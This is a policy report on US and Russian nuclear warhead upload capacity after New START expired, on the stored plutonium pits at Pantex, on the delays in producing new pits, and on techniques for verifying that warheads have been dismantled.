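Pavel Podvig, an independent analyst of Russian forces, wrote on his website, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2026), that the United States could go from New START's 1,550 warheads to about 3,500. His upper figure agrees with Knox's. However, the 1,550 counts only one warhead per bomber, while the 3,500 counts every bomber weapon. Under the treaty's rules, a full upload would give about 2,760 warheads (800 on Minutemen, 1,920 on Tridents and 43 for the bombers). If every bomber weapon is counted in both figures, the increase is 1,830, from 1,670 to 3,500. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* (2026) cites a similar figure of 1,900 within a decade.

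The 3,500 figure is better read as a maximum than as a forecast. It includes practically every strategic warhead in the American stockpile, so the United States would have no spares left if one type of warhead failed. Some of the warheads are inactive and would need work before they could be deployed. Kristensen and colleagues write that the government plans to retire several hundred reserve warheads before 2030, which could be before the Air Force had finished reloading its Minuteman missiles.

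The United States could have roughly 2,700 warheads deployed by the end of the first year. This estimate assumes 480 more weapons at bomber bases, 400 to 500 more warheads on submarines, and two extra warheads on each of about 50 Minuteman missiles. Crews, trucks and submarine schedules would be the main limit that year, while the supply of warheads would matter more in later years.

### What Russia could load

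Knox's figures for Russia come from the same series of estimates.

| Weapon | Deployed | Maximum | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICBMs | 878 | 1,254 | 376 |
| Submarine missiles | 640 | 992 | 352 |
| Bombers | 200 | 586 | 386 |
| Total | 1,718 | 2,832 | 1,114 |

Kristensen and colleagues give a lower estimate in the 2026 edition of the Notebook, with 1,796 strategic warheads on deployed forces and 810 in storage. Loading all the stored warheads would bring the deployed total to 2,606, an increase of 45 percent, although the Notebook also repeats an older estimate of up to 60 percent.

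Russia would load warheads in the same order as the United States. ICBMs would take longest, though much would depend on the type of missile. A Yars holds only a few warheads, so a crew might add only one or two. An SS-18 can hold ten, so a crew could add several in a single visit if the missile is now only partly full. The SS-18s are old, however, and Kristensen and Korda report that their replacement, the Sarmat, is more than eight years late and has failed far more tests than it has passed. Russia tested one successfully in May 2026.

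It is hard to say whether Russia would run out of warheads or places to mount them first. Analysts estimate both largely from the launchers they can see, so the two estimates are not independent. Knox notes that some analysts think Russia could add thousands more warheads, because it reveals so little and can make new ones. No comparable public evidence supports a number that high.

### From suspension to Shenzhen

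Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START in February 2023. The United States protested that the treaty had no provision for suspension. Putin wanted Washington to end its support for Ukraine before Russia would return, and he wanted future talks to include the British and French arsenals. In late March, a senior Russian diplomat said Moscow had stopped sharing all information about its nuclear forces, including notices of missile tests (Isachenkov, 2023, *Russia stops sharing missile test info with US, opens drills*). The United States withheld its own data in response and has published no totals since May 2023. But the two countries were exchanging standard launch notices when the treaty expired.

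Russia said throughout that it would stay within the numerical limits. On 22 September 2025 Putin offered to do so for a year after the treaty expired, if the United States did the same. He did not offer to restore inspections or data exchanges. Trump said the proposal sounded like a good idea, but in January 2026 he told an interviewer, "If it expires, it expires."

Podvig suggested that the United States could have made a counteroffer, accepting the limits if Russia resumed data exchanges and notifications. These do not require a treaty, but inspections do, partly because inspectors need legal immunity. He expected Russia to refuse but thought the request reasonable.

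The treaty expired on 5 February. That day Trump called it badly negotiated and said American experts should work on a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty". Axios reported that negotiators in Abu Dhabi had discussed keeping to the limits informally for six months. According to Liang, the Kremlin's spokesman confirmed the discussions but American officials did not. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026) reports that on 17 February Christopher Yeaw, the assistant secretary of state for arms control, said he knew of no such agreement and that the matter was "still in the President's hands". Yeaw also issued a statement rejecting Putin's offer.

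Russian Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov told parliament on 11 February that Russia would respect New START's limits only as long as the United States did.

Nuclear weapons returned to the agenda on 19 November, when Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping talked for 80 minutes in Shenzhen during an Asia-Pacific summit. *Trump seeks nuclear cuts at summit with Putin and Xi* (Höller, 2026) reports that the American push to discuss reductions surprised many observers. The presidents' joint declaration repeated that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation, but it set no limits and no date for negotiations. *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (Arms Control Association, 2026) points out that the same countries, with Britain and France, had made a stronger statement on disarmament in 2022.

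The next day Sergei Ryabkov, Russia's deputy foreign minister, said there were no grounds for saying that a formal dialogue would begin with the United States, with or without China, according to *Рябков* (2026), a report by the Russian state broadcaster RT quoting the news agency TASS.

### Has either side begun to upload?

The most direct assessment is Acton and Panda's July 2026 study for the Carnegie Endowment, *Nuclear Weapons and the Future of American Power*. They knew of no case in which either country had exceeded New START's limits since the treaty expired, though they expected the restraint to end soon. Later statements are consistent with this. In late October Balzer was still recommending an upload, and in December the Arms Control Association urged the nuclear powers to pledge not to add warheads to their missiles and bombers.

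The United States has made some preparations. A July 2025 law provided $62 million to reopen submarine tubes, with work allowed from 1 March 2026. Congress had already authorized the Air Force to restore nuclear equipment to its converted B-52s, but had not required it to. In February Thomas DiNanno, the undersecretary of state for arms control, said the country had stored nuclear capacity it could use "if directed by the president". No such order is public. The strategy that Elbridge Colby previewed in August emphasizes tactical weapons instead, according to *Pentagon plots new nuclear options for Trump* (Phillips, 2026). In September he told the Senate that the Pentagon was increasing the president's nuclear options, according to testimony published in *Trump's Finger Gets Closer to Nuclear Button* (Klippenstein, 2026).

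The Minuteman missile test on the eve of the Shenzhen meeting is not evidence of an upload either. *US tests nuclear-capable missile before Trump, Xi, Putin summit* (Cook, 2026) reports that the missile was unarmed and that the Air Force said it had scheduled the launch years earlier.

The evidence for Russia is weaker. Kristensen and colleagues think it has stayed below the limits, yet they estimate that it has 892 warheads on its ICBMs and 704 on its submarine missiles. That total of 1,596 is 46 over the old ceiling of 1,550, without counting any bombers. The estimates are too rough for such a small difference to prove a violation, but they show that Russia has little room to add warheads before it passes the ceiling.

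Without inspections, outsiders could easily miss a small upload by either country. Either government could load a few dozen warheads and say nothing.

### Should the United States upload now?

Supporters of an upload first point to China, whose stockpile has grown from the low 200s in 2019 to about 620 warheads. The Pentagon expects it to exceed 1,000 by 2030. China has also built hundreds of missile silos. American planners generally assign two warheads to each silo to be confident of destroying it, so they say they need 200 more warheads for every 100 new silos. Many of them also want to be able to fight Russia and China at the same time.

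Austin Long, a former Pentagon official, told CFR that he favors a "modest" upload to cover the growing number of Chinese targets. Uploading would be quicker than building new weapons and could also fill a gap in the missile force, since the Minuteman's replacement is years late. The Air Force calculated in 2020 that a three-year delay could leave about 85 fewer ICBMs on alert.

Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, accepts that China's build-up calls for a response. But in Senate testimony two days before the treaty expired in February, she argued against giving up its limits because that would free Russia from them too. She said another year under the limits would not hinder any American preparations against China and would spare the United States from facing "a rapid Russian upload campaign" at the same time.

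The public estimates support only part of her warning. The United States has more strategic warheads in storage than Russia, and the two countries would need about the same time to load each type of weapon, so Russia would not obviously be ahead after a year. Its advantage would come later, because it can probably make new warheads in large numbers. Acton and Panda report that Los Alamos, the only American site now making plutonium pits, has made fewer than ten a year. Once the United States had loaded its reserve, it could add few warheads for a long time.

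The US Air Force and Navy are replacing their missiles, submarines and bombers all at once, and Michael Elliott, a former military representative at the New START talks, warned CFR that adding warheads could compete with that work. Knox explains that Minutemen with several warheads would also be more attractive targets, which would put more pressure on a president to launch them before they could be destroyed.

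Jane Vaynman, a former State Department adviser, doubts that an upload would solve the problem it is meant to address, because Russia and China could respond by adding warheads of their own. The objections about crews and Minutemen apply less to Long's more limited version. Putting a few hundred extra warheads on submarines would take months rather than years and leave much of the reserve intact. But it would end Lavrov's conditional pledge if it took the United States past 1,550 warheads, and the country has room for only about 140 more under the treaty's counting rules.

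In January, Podvig described an intermediate course on his website, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, in which the United States would declare itself free of the limits but neither upload warheads nor promise not to. He thought this unlikely, but it was roughly what had happened by December. The United States has had most of the extra time Gottemoeller wanted without making the promise she recommended. Putin's offer covers only the year to February 2027, and he has said he will then consider whether to continue.

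## What happens to the plutonium cores of dismantled American warheads?

If the United States loaded all its spare warheads and wanted more, it could use the plutonium cores, or pits, of warheads it has already dismantled. Most of these pits are still intact. Until 1989 the country recycled old pits into new ones at Rocky Flats. After that plant closed, the Pantex plant in Texas kept removing pits from warheads but had nowhere to send them. Pantex (2024) still calls their storage there "interim".

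### Inside Pantex

After technicians separate a pit from its explosive, they seal it in a stainless steel container that looks like an oil drum and put it in a bunker. The plutonium already sits inside a thin shell of another metal, and the container adds a second barrier. These barriers matter because plutonium forms an oxide when it corrodes or burns, and inhaling that oxide can cause cancer.

The government's declassified figures show how many warheads Pantex has taken apart.

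| Fiscal years | Warheads dismantled | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1994–1998 | 5,386 | 1,077 |
| 1999–2006 | 1,813 | 227 |
| 2007–2008 | 1,193 | 597 |
| 2009–2017 | 2,580 | 287 |
| 2018–2020 | 711 | 237 |
| 2021–2023 | 405 | 135 |

These figures help check estimates of how many pits are in storage. Texas Radiation Online's *Pantex Plutonium Plant*, an undated amateur web page, says the plant held 12,067 pits in 1999 and had a limit of 20,000. Pantex dismantled about 6,500 more warheads from 2000 to 2023. If each left one pit and the plant sent none elsewhere, it would have had about 18,600 pits by then. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Agency Releases Environmental Impact Statement* (2026) gives a lower figure of more than 15,000, while Kristensen and colleagues estimate roughly 20,000.

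At the 2023 rate of 69 warheads a year, Pantex would need about 19 years to clear the current queue of 1,342 retired warheads. The slowdown leaves more weapons at a stage where a government could reactivate them in months. It doesn't prove that the government wants to keep them, since refurbishing other warheads uses the same rooms and technicians. Storage could also become a problem, because by the same rough count, the pits from the whole queue would bring Pantex to about its storage limit.

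NNSA does not publish how many pits are surplus and how many it holds in reserve. The government announces its surplus in tons of plutonium, some of which is not in pits. It can also change what it counts as surplus. According to the Blue Ridge Environmental Defense League, a campaign group, the Department of Energy took an undisclosed number of pits off the surplus list in 1998 and renamed them "national security assets".

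### Using an old pit again

The easiest way to reuse a pit is to put it back in the same type of warhead, as Pantex does after inspections. The Department of Defense's handbook notes that many current weapons have been disassembled at least once as test samples. Sometimes the inspection destroys the pit. *Plutonium Pits*, an archived NNSA web page, explains that destructive inspections left the W88 submarine warhead short of replacement pits during nearly 15 years when the agency could not make any.

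NNSA can also keep the pit and replace much of what surrounds it, as it did with the W76 and is doing with the W80 cruise-missile warhead.

A more ambitious option is to move the pit into a different weapon. After the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty permanently eliminated the Pershing II missile, the United States reused the nuclear parts of the missile's W85 warheads in B61-10 bombs, which are carried by aircraft. Designers also planned to use pits from the W68, an old submarine warhead, in the W89, a warhead for a new air-launched missile. The government canceled the missile in 1991, before the W89 entered production.

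Moving a pit into another warhead is risky because a small error can ruin the whole weapon. The physicists Richard Garwin and Frank von Hippel describe how a pit detonates in their foreword to Spaulding's *Plutonium Pit Production* (2025), a report for the Union of Concerned Scientists. The first burst of fission releases energy equal to only hundreds of tons of chemical explosive. This heats deuterium and tritium gas inside the pit until it fuses. The fusion releases neutrons, which split more plutonium and raise the yield to about ten thousand tons, enough to set off the second stage. If the explosive compresses the pit slightly less than the designers expected, the gas may not fuse properly and the second stage may fail.

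Engineers tested a pit's original warhead design underground, but changing the explosive around the pit alters how it is compressed. The weapons laboratories want to use "insensitive" explosive, which is much less likely to go off in an accident, but a pit designed for the older kind may not work with it. Without new nuclear tests, designers would have to rely on computer models, old test data and experiments without a nuclear explosion. The Department of Energy's *Draft Pit Production PEIS* (2026), an environmental impact statement, acknowledges that designs without extensive test histories require further work on certification methods.

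The stored pits best suited to reuse are those that can go into a design close to the one in which they were tested. The Union of Concerned Scientists believes that thousands are suitable for reuse, but nobody outside the government can check how many would pass certification.

### Why not make new ones?

Congress has required NNSA to produce at least 80 pits a year by 2030, with interim targets of 10 in 2024, 20 in 2025 and 30 in 2026. A 2018 plan assigns 30 a year to Los Alamos in New Mexico and 50 to the Savannah River Site in South Carolina.

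Neither Los Alamos nor Savannah River is close to its production target. Acton and Panda's figure for Los Alamos, fewer than ten pits a year, is below even the 2024 target. The Washington Times (2025) reports that NNSA would not say whether the laboratory had met its legal requirement. Savannah River has made no pits, and its plant will not operate until 2035, according to *GAO* (2026), the local watchdog SRS Watch's summary of a federal audit. Scheber's *Responsive Infrastructure* (2025) notes that in 2015 NNSA planned for Los Alamos alone to be capable of making 50 to 80 pits a year by 2023.

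At Savannah River, NNSA is converting an unfinished factory that was supposed to turn surplus weapons plutonium, including plutonium from old pits, into reactor fuel. The building may now be used to produce new pits. Tri-Valley CAREs' *Why Expanded Plutonium Pit Production is Wrong* (2026), a campaign briefing that draws on the department's budget request, reports that the estimated cost of the conversion has risen from $11 billion to $25 billion. GAO found that, as of April 2026, NNSA still had no life-cycle cost estimate for the program as a whole that met the auditors' standards, though it expected to finish one in December.

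NNSA may nevertheless expand its plans. In September 2024 a federal judge ruled that the agency had not properly considered the environmental effects of using two sites, according to Arms Control Today's *NNSA Assessing Environmental Impact of Pit Production*. NNSA therefore had to prepare an impact statement, which considers much higher output. The Department of Energy's *Plutonium Pit Production PEIS* (2026), a set of posters for public hearings, gives a maximum of 125 pits a year at Savannah River. With a surge to 80 at Los Alamos, the total would be 205.

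These delays make stored pits valuable. Making 1,000 new pits would take Los Alamos a century at ten a year. The two sites together would take 12 and a half years at the legal target of 80 a year, or about five years at 205 a year. Stored pits already exist, so the main limits on using them are certification and how quickly Pantex can assemble warheads. They would also be available if an accident stopped production at Los Alamos. In 2011 staff there mishandled plutonium rods for a photograph, and the resulting safety crisis shut the plutonium building for several years.

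Critics argue that the stored pits make most of the new production unnecessary. Von Hippel, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *NNSA Moves to Expand Plutonium Pit Production* (2020), said the target of 80 pits a year came from dividing 4,000 pits by 50 years, although the country had fewer than 2,000 deployed. NNSA bases the target on the size of the stockpile, the aging of the pits and the need for a flexible industry, according to a news report republished by the Los Alamos Study Group, a watchdog organization. Spaulding and Asplund counter in *The US government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits* (2026) that the government's own scientific advisers found no imminent risk from aging.

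The case for haste looks weakest for the W87-1, the first warhead due to receive new pits. Garwin and von Hippel write that NNSA plans 800 W87-1s for 400 ICBMs, even though there are enough existing W87s to arm every missile with one. The extra warheads would let the Air Force put several on each missile again, so new production would be a geopolitical hedge as well as a way to maintain the arsenal. The case for having some production capacity is stronger. The Heritage Foundation (2021), a conservative think tank that supports production, thinks the inactive stockpile is probably larger because the country can't make new warheads. New factories might therefore allow a smaller reserve, as earlier administrations promised.

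Old pits would be needed in either case. The United States stopped making plutonium for weapons in the late 1980s, so the metal for new pits has to come from existing stocks.

### Making a pit hard to reuse

A state can put a pit further out of reach in several ways.

| Treatment | What it changes | What a state would need to reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed storage | Nothing | A warhead that can use the pit |
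| Crushing or cutting | The precise shape | A plant to melt the metal and make a new pit |
| Conversion to oxide | The metal becomes powder | Chemical processing, then a new pit |
| Dilution and burial | Other materials contaminate the powder, deep underground | Excavation and purification, then the steps above |
| Use as reactor fuel | Fission consumes some plutonium and makes the rest highly radioactive | Remote-controlled reprocessing, which would yield plutonium less suited to weapons |

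Crushing is the simplest of these and normally offers modest protection, because a state with a working pit factory can recast the metal. The United States has no such factory of any significant size. If it crushed 5,000 pits today, it would need more than 60 years to replace them, even at its legal target of 80 a year. Russia has kept its warhead plants running, so it could probably reverse the same step much more easily. Crushing would also offer less protection in the United States once the Savannah River plant opened.

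The government chose a more thorough method for its surplus plutonium but has applied it to relatively few pits. Los Alamos takes some pits apart and converts the plutonium to oxide on a small production line. NNSA abandoned plans for a full-scale conversion plant and later abandoned the reactor-fuel factory. It then decided to dilute the oxide and bury it in the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, a repository in New Mexico salt beds. At least 15,000 pits are still at Pantex, so most of the plutonium from dismantled warheads remains in the form that is easiest to reuse.

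### The offer to reactor companies

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of Energy to stop diluting and burying surplus plutonium, except where it had legal obligations to South Carolina. The department had agreed in 2020 to remove 9.5 metric tons from that state by 2037. *Trump Administration Providing Weapons Grade Plutonium to Sam Altman* (Wilkins, 2025) reported that the department invited companies in October 2025 to apply for up to 19 metric tons of weapons-grade plutonium. On 27 May 2026 it began negotiations with five companies: Exodys Energy, Flibe Energy, Oklo, SHINE Technologies and Standard Nuclear (Department of Energy, 2026). The negotiations cover nearly 20 metric tons, enough for about 5,000 warheads at roughly 4 kilograms each.

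The plan could eventually make these cuts more permanent than burial would. Years in a reactor make plutonium less attractive for weapons and much more dangerous to handle, whereas diluted plutonium in a salt mine keeps its weapons-grade composition. The order also leaves the material designated as surplus, so the United States still meets the narrow 1994 standard, which bars surplus material from new weapons.

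The government has halted a working disposal method before its replacement exists. Each company that takes the plutonium must pay for its own processing plant, from design to decommissioning. The United States has no operating reactor built for plutonium fuel (Kovac, 2026, *Trump plan to give start-ups plutonium harvested from Cold War–era nuclear weapons*). The reactor-fuel factory at Savannah River failed despite far more public funding. If the companies also fail, the country will have lost several years and will still have the plutonium.

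Making American rearmament harder also conflicts with keeping weapons material away from everyone else. Scott Roecker of the Nuclear Threat Initiative told Kovac that obtaining enough material is the hardest step in getting a nuclear weapon. Moving plutonium from a few military sites to several companies would create more opportunities for theft. The department has promised binding safeguards and independent oversight, but its announcement did not include the international inspection that NPT members encouraged in 2010 for surplus material.

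In September, the South Carolina Environmental Law Project demanded a public environmental review of the plan, according to nuclear-news' *Public Interest Groups Warn National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) on Plutonium Giveaway* (2026). The threat of a lawsuit is credible because the group represented the plaintiffs who forced NNSA to review its plans for new pits.

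## How can outsiders check that a warhead is gone for good?

To confirm that a warhead is gone for good, inspectors must establish that the object in front of them is a real warhead, that its owner took it apart, and that its plutonium or uranium stays out of new weapons. They must do this without learning how the warhead works, because its design could help another country build a bomb, and the NPT forbids nuclear-weapon states from giving such help. An established nuclear power could also copy the design or work out countermeasures. No state has yet tried to verify the dismantlement of nuclear weapons under an arms control agreement with another (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026, *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*).

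### Keeping the warhead in sight

The most direct method is an unbroken chain of custody. Inspectors watch a crew take a warhead off its missile and place it in a container, then attach a seal that would show if anyone opened the lid. Cameras and more seals cover storage and transport. At the dismantlement plant, inspectors search the empty work cell, wait outside while technicians take the warhead apart, then search the cell again and measure what comes out. If the chain of custody is intact, the plutonium in the outgoing container came from that missile.

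In 1997 the Department of Energy studied how outsiders might check that warheads were dismantled at Pantex, in case START III required such checks. The study compared four schemes and rated each with and without the sharing of secret weapon data.

| Where inspectors could go | Confidence without weapon data | Confidence with weapon data | Chance of Russian agreement, without weapon data | Cost of first inspection |
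|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storage areas, up to the gate of the dismantlement area | Low | Moderate | High | $2.5 million |
| Storage areas, plus a permanent checkpoint around a separate dismantlement zone | Moderate | High | Low | $12 million |
| Storage areas, plus custody to and from each work cell | Moderate | Moderate to high | Moderate | $6.5 million |
| Storage areas, plus watching the work directly or by camera | Moderate | High | Low | $6.5 million |

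Under the checkpoint scheme, inspectors would also live near the plant permanently, at $5.5 million a year. Under the other schemes, each later inspection would cost $120,000 to $200,000. Mayhew and colleagues convert the range for a first inspection to between $4.8 million and $23 million in 2024 prices. These were planning estimates for a single American plant, and Russia had four. Even so, secrecy is a much bigger obstacle than these costs, which are tiny beside the $25 billion now expected for the Savannah River pit factory.

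All four ratings apply only if the object arriving at Pantex is a nuclear warhead. The study warned that proving this might require a chain of custody starting at the missile or military depot. This is a problem for reserve warheads because inspectors would first see them in a bunker, in containers that could hold anything. Warheads taken from missiles are more likely to be real, since a state is unlikely to keep fakes on missiles it relies on.

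### Tests that answer only yes or no

Inspectors can also measure a few properties, or attributes, that any warhead of a given kind should have. The raw measurements would reveal secrets, so the instrument is used with an information barrier, equipment and procedures that let inspectors see only a "pass" or "fail".

The United States, Russia and the IAEA developed such a test for plutonium in the Trilateral Initiative, which ran from 1996 to 2002. Shea, in *The Trilateral Initiative*, gives an insider's account, having headed the IAEA office responsible. The test had three stages:

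1. A detector measures the gamma rays coming from the container, whose energies show whether plutonium is present.
2. The same measurement gives the proportions of two isotopes. The sample passes if it has at least ten times as much plutonium-239 as plutonium-240, as weapons plutonium does.
3. A count of neutrons, combined with the gamma readings, gives the mass of plutonium, which must exceed an agreed minimum.

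Any large enough piece of weapons-grade plutonium would pass, whether or not it had ever been in a warhead, so a state could submit spare metal and keep its pits. The three parties accepted this after deciding that trying to prove each item was a warhead or warhead part raised far greater security problems. They aimed instead to lock up whatever plutonium the owner submitted.

After the test, inspectors would seal and monitor the container until it went to a conversion plant. They would treat the plant as what VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative* calls a "black box". They would check every container going in, measure the unclassified material coming out, and visit once a year to make sure that no warhead parts were accumulating inside. The owner could not take the plutonium back, although it can take back material it places under IAEA safeguards voluntarily.

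The negotiators also had to decide the smallest amount of cheating that inspectors should be able to detect. They assumed that the loss of about 1 percent of the monitored stock could signal a strategic change. If 1 percent of a store of 5,000 pits, or 50 pits, were missing or fake, inspectors who opened about 290 containers at random would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one.

Shea's later symposium paper, *The Trilateral Initiative* (2014), counts 98 joint events over the six years. By November 2001 the two countries had almost agreed on a model contract with the IAEA and had largely settled the arrangements for one storage site each, at Mayak in Russia and Savannah River in the United States. The new Bush and Putin administrations then lost interest. In 2002 they declared the work a success and left each state to make its own agreement with the IAEA, but neither did.

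The final report found no technical problem that would prevent the IAEA from doing the job. That was optimistic, because nobody had solved the problem of trust in the equipment. According to Mayhew and colleagues, the test would have begun with the IAEA handing its instrument to the host country. The host's security officers would take it apart, using methods they would not disclose, to make sure it could not be used to steal secrets. If they rejected it, they would not say why and might not return it. If they approved it, the IAEA could no longer be sure that they had not altered it to show a "pass" every time.

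Norway and the United Kingdom tried to avoid this by building an instrument together. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) describes a portable, battery-powered device that uses standard commercial parts and checks only the ratio of the two plutonium isotopes. The team tested it on real plutonium in 2012 at Dounreay, a nuclear site in Scotland, then improved the analysis and tested it again in 2014 on internationally recognized plutonium samples. The device can confirm weapons-grade plutonium in a laboratory, but the partners were still working out how far to trust a "pass" from an unknown object in the field.

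### Comparing a warhead with a genuine one

An attribute test can confirm that an object contains the right material, while template comparison tests whether the material is arranged as it would be in a warhead. Inspectors choose a deployed missile at random, take one of its warheads as a reference, and measure it. Every later warhead of that type must match that measurement. This would expose a lump of plutonium in a warhead casing. But if the host managed to replace the reference with a fake, matching fakes would pass and real warheads would fail. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) acknowledges that any template method has this weakness.

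A template is also a detailed record of a secret design. In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to compare two warheads without recording the design of either. They borrowed from cryptography the zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true while revealing nothing else.

Inspectors would fire neutrons through the warhead at a bank of detectors, tubes of gel in which passing neutrons leave bubbles. Normally the bubbles would form a shadow picture of the warhead. To prevent this, the host would expose the detectors in private beforehand, so that they already hold the negative of the picture.

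Suppose a detector would collect 1,200 bubbles with nothing in front of it and 700 behind a genuine warhead. The host preloads it with 500. After the test it holds 1,200, and so does every other detector, apart from random scatter. The inspectors could have predicted this uniform result, so they learn only that the warhead matches. A fake that lets more neutrons through might add 800 bubbles instead of 700, and the total of 1,300 would reveal the fake.

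The host could try to cheat by preloading the detectors with the negative of the fake. The protocol therefore requires a set of preloaded detectors for each object, including the reference, and the inspectors decide at random which set goes with which object. If the host presents one genuine reference and nine fakes, with one honest set of detectors and nine dishonest ones, everything matches only if the inspectors happen to pair the honest set with the reference. The probability of that is 1 in 10. If the test also misses a mismatch 10 percent of the time, the host escapes detection with a probability of 0.1 + (0.9 × 0.1), or 19 percent. A second independent round would cut that to less than 4 percent.

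*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) reports a test of the central idea at Princeton. Two-inch cubes of steel and aluminum stood in for the warhead, with seven detectors behind them. The arrangement that matched the reference gave a flat result. Three fakes, with the pattern reversed or a steel cube added or removed, clearly stood out. A fourth, with one aluminum cube in place of a steel one, was harder to catch. A genuine object would produce a deviation that large about 1.3 percent of the time, so inspectors would probably want to repeat the test.

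The team used one angle, one neutron energy and no nuclear material, so the result proves the principle but does not demonstrate a working inspection system. The method protects secrets only if the host is honest and careful. If the preload is wrong, part of the object's shape stays visible, and that risk may discourage the host from cheating.

A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) uses slower neutrons, because each isotope absorbs them at characteristic energies. In Engel and Danagoulian's *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (2019), the host hides the warhead's composition by putting an extra filter in the beam. Inspectors measure the reference and the candidate through the same filter, so they can tell whether the two match, but not how much of the absorption comes from the warhead rather than the filter.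 The detector has a single pixel, so it cannot form a picture. *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification* (2026) studies the mathematics of single-pixel measurements for a related MIT design.

In the newest experiment on the problem that the Trilateral Initiative left open, Kowitt and colleagues built an information barrier without computer chips. Its roughly 500 ordinary electronic parts are each large enough to X-ray or cut open, and only 15 carry the raw signal. The inspector sees two totals, one for a range of energies that uranium-235 absorbs and one for a range that it does not. The ratio between them was 0.372 for highly enriched uranium and 0.482 for depleted uranium, a difference of six standard deviations.

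Under one proposed procedure for sharing the equipment, the inspectors bring several identical copies and the host takes all but two of them apart. The host can then search for hidden transmitters as thoroughly as it likes without touching the machines that the inspectors will use. If two of ten copies were doctored, both would escape disassembly one time in 45, but a single doctored copy would escape one time in five.

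This is probably the most promising answer so far to the Trilateral problem, but it covers only part of the apparatus. Kowitt and colleagues have not worked out how to authenticate the detector, power supply or neutron source. They also have not tested the barrier with plutonium, realistic warhead shapes, or a fake that has the right material in the wrong shape.

### Rehearsals

Laboratory tests leave out the guards, fire regulations and locked doors of a real weapons site. In 2008, Norway and the United Kingdom began rehearsing inspections under these conditions, with Norway playing the nuclear power and the United Kingdom the inspector. Hoibraten (2011) describes this as the first collaboration of its kind between a nuclear-weapon state and a state without such weapons. They started with the task they thought was easiest, following one warhead out of many. According to the UK government,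 the teams negotiated access in December 2008 and followed the dismantlement of a notional warhead in June 2009.

In December 2010 the British and Norwegian teams swapped roles and moved to a British nuclear weapons site. The Norwegians, now the inspectors, had to learn their way around a storage building, examine the warhead containers, and plan how to seal and measure them. The organizers told the British hosts to put security first and to answer requests rather than volunteer help.

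The visit went badly. The hosts would not provide building plans, and their vague descriptions led the Norwegians to misunderstand what the building was for. The inspectors could not move around freely, which kept them from identifying possible routes for smuggling material out. The hosts also refused to discuss how they had built the containers, so the inspectors could not judge whether a seal would work. Rules on explosives and fire safety cut into their time and made it hard for them to talk to one another.

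The exercise suggests that good instruments are of little use without detailed procedures agreed in advance. Norway and the United Kingdom concluded that inspectors would need long discussions and several visits before the real work began. The exercise does not prove that such inspections must fail, because the organizers had deliberately made the hosts unhelpful.

The International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification, a coalition of about 25 countries led by the US State Department and the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), divides a warhead's path out of service into 14 steps. Participants walked through steps 6 to 10, which cover dismantlement, and concluded that multinational monitoring should be possible, though difficult problems remained. The partnership also ran a hands-on exercise in 2019 and later repeated it, according to NTI's *Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement Exercises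 Build Foundation for Trust and Expertise*.

### Five hundred tons of uranium

The clearest completed case is the 1993 highly enriched uranium (HEU) purchase agreement. Russia diluted 500 metric tons of HEU from weapons and sold it to the United States for reactor fuel. The last delivery arrived in 2013.

American monitors never saw Russian technicians take a warhead apart or cut up its uranium parts. They could look at containers of weapon components, take gamma measurements between stages, and watch the later chemical processing and dilution. Russian monitors watched American factories make the fuel. Washington had for a time insisted on more intrusive checks, a demand that Mayhew and colleagues think could have prevented any agreement.

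The arrangement worked partly because diluting uranium is cheap and the product is valuable. It also made the cut hard to undo, since Russia would have to enrich new uranium to replace what it had sold. But the monitors could not tell how many warheads Russia had dismantled or how many it still had.

A similar agreement in 2000 committed the United States and Russia to each dispose of 34 metric tons of surplus weapons plutonium, mainly by using it as reactor fuel. The agreement ended inconclusively after the United States came to prefer diluting and burying the plutonium, which Russia criticized as too easy to reverse.

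### From guarded storage to demolished factories

Mayhew and colleagues rank the steps toward disarmament by how hard each would be to reverse. They define rearmament as producing at least ten weapons. The first step is removing warheads from disabled missiles and aircraft.

| Step | Effect on irreversibility | Time needed to rearm | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor stored warheads and pits | Limited | Little, but inspectors should notice | Storage sites are extremely secret |
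| Destroy pits | Moderate | Months to a year with a working pit factory, years without | Inspectors must not see the design |
| Stop making pits | Moderate | Months or years more | A secret workshop could escape notice |
| Destroy pit factories | Significant | Several years | Monitoring must continue for a long time |
| Dispose of weapons plutonium and uranium | Significant | At least two to five years more | Plutonium disposal is slow and expensive |
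| Destroy military plants that produce them | Significant | About five years more | Civil plants could take over |
| Stop funding weapons laboratories | Significant | No estimate | Civil research can preserve the same skills |
| Destroy civil enrichment and reprocessing plants as well | Significant | Five to ten years more | Countries that depend on nuclear power would resist |

The times are expert judgments. The threshold of ten weapons suits a nearly disarmed world better than the present one, because ten extra warheads would hardly matter to a rival with thousands.

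Monitored storage would warn a rival if warheads were leaving their bunkers, though the warning would be short if the warheads were going to bombers. In their VERTIC study *Irreversibility in Nuclear Disarmament*, Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo (2011) make the general point that monitoring can deter a state from rearming but cannot physically stop it.

Destroying pits adds a physical obstacle to rebuilding the warhead and makes the later steps easier to verify. Once a pit has lost its shape, most of its secrets are gone, so inspectors from countries without nuclear weapons can take a larger part. But the owner must first let someone confirm that the pit was real, and the methods for doing that are unproven.

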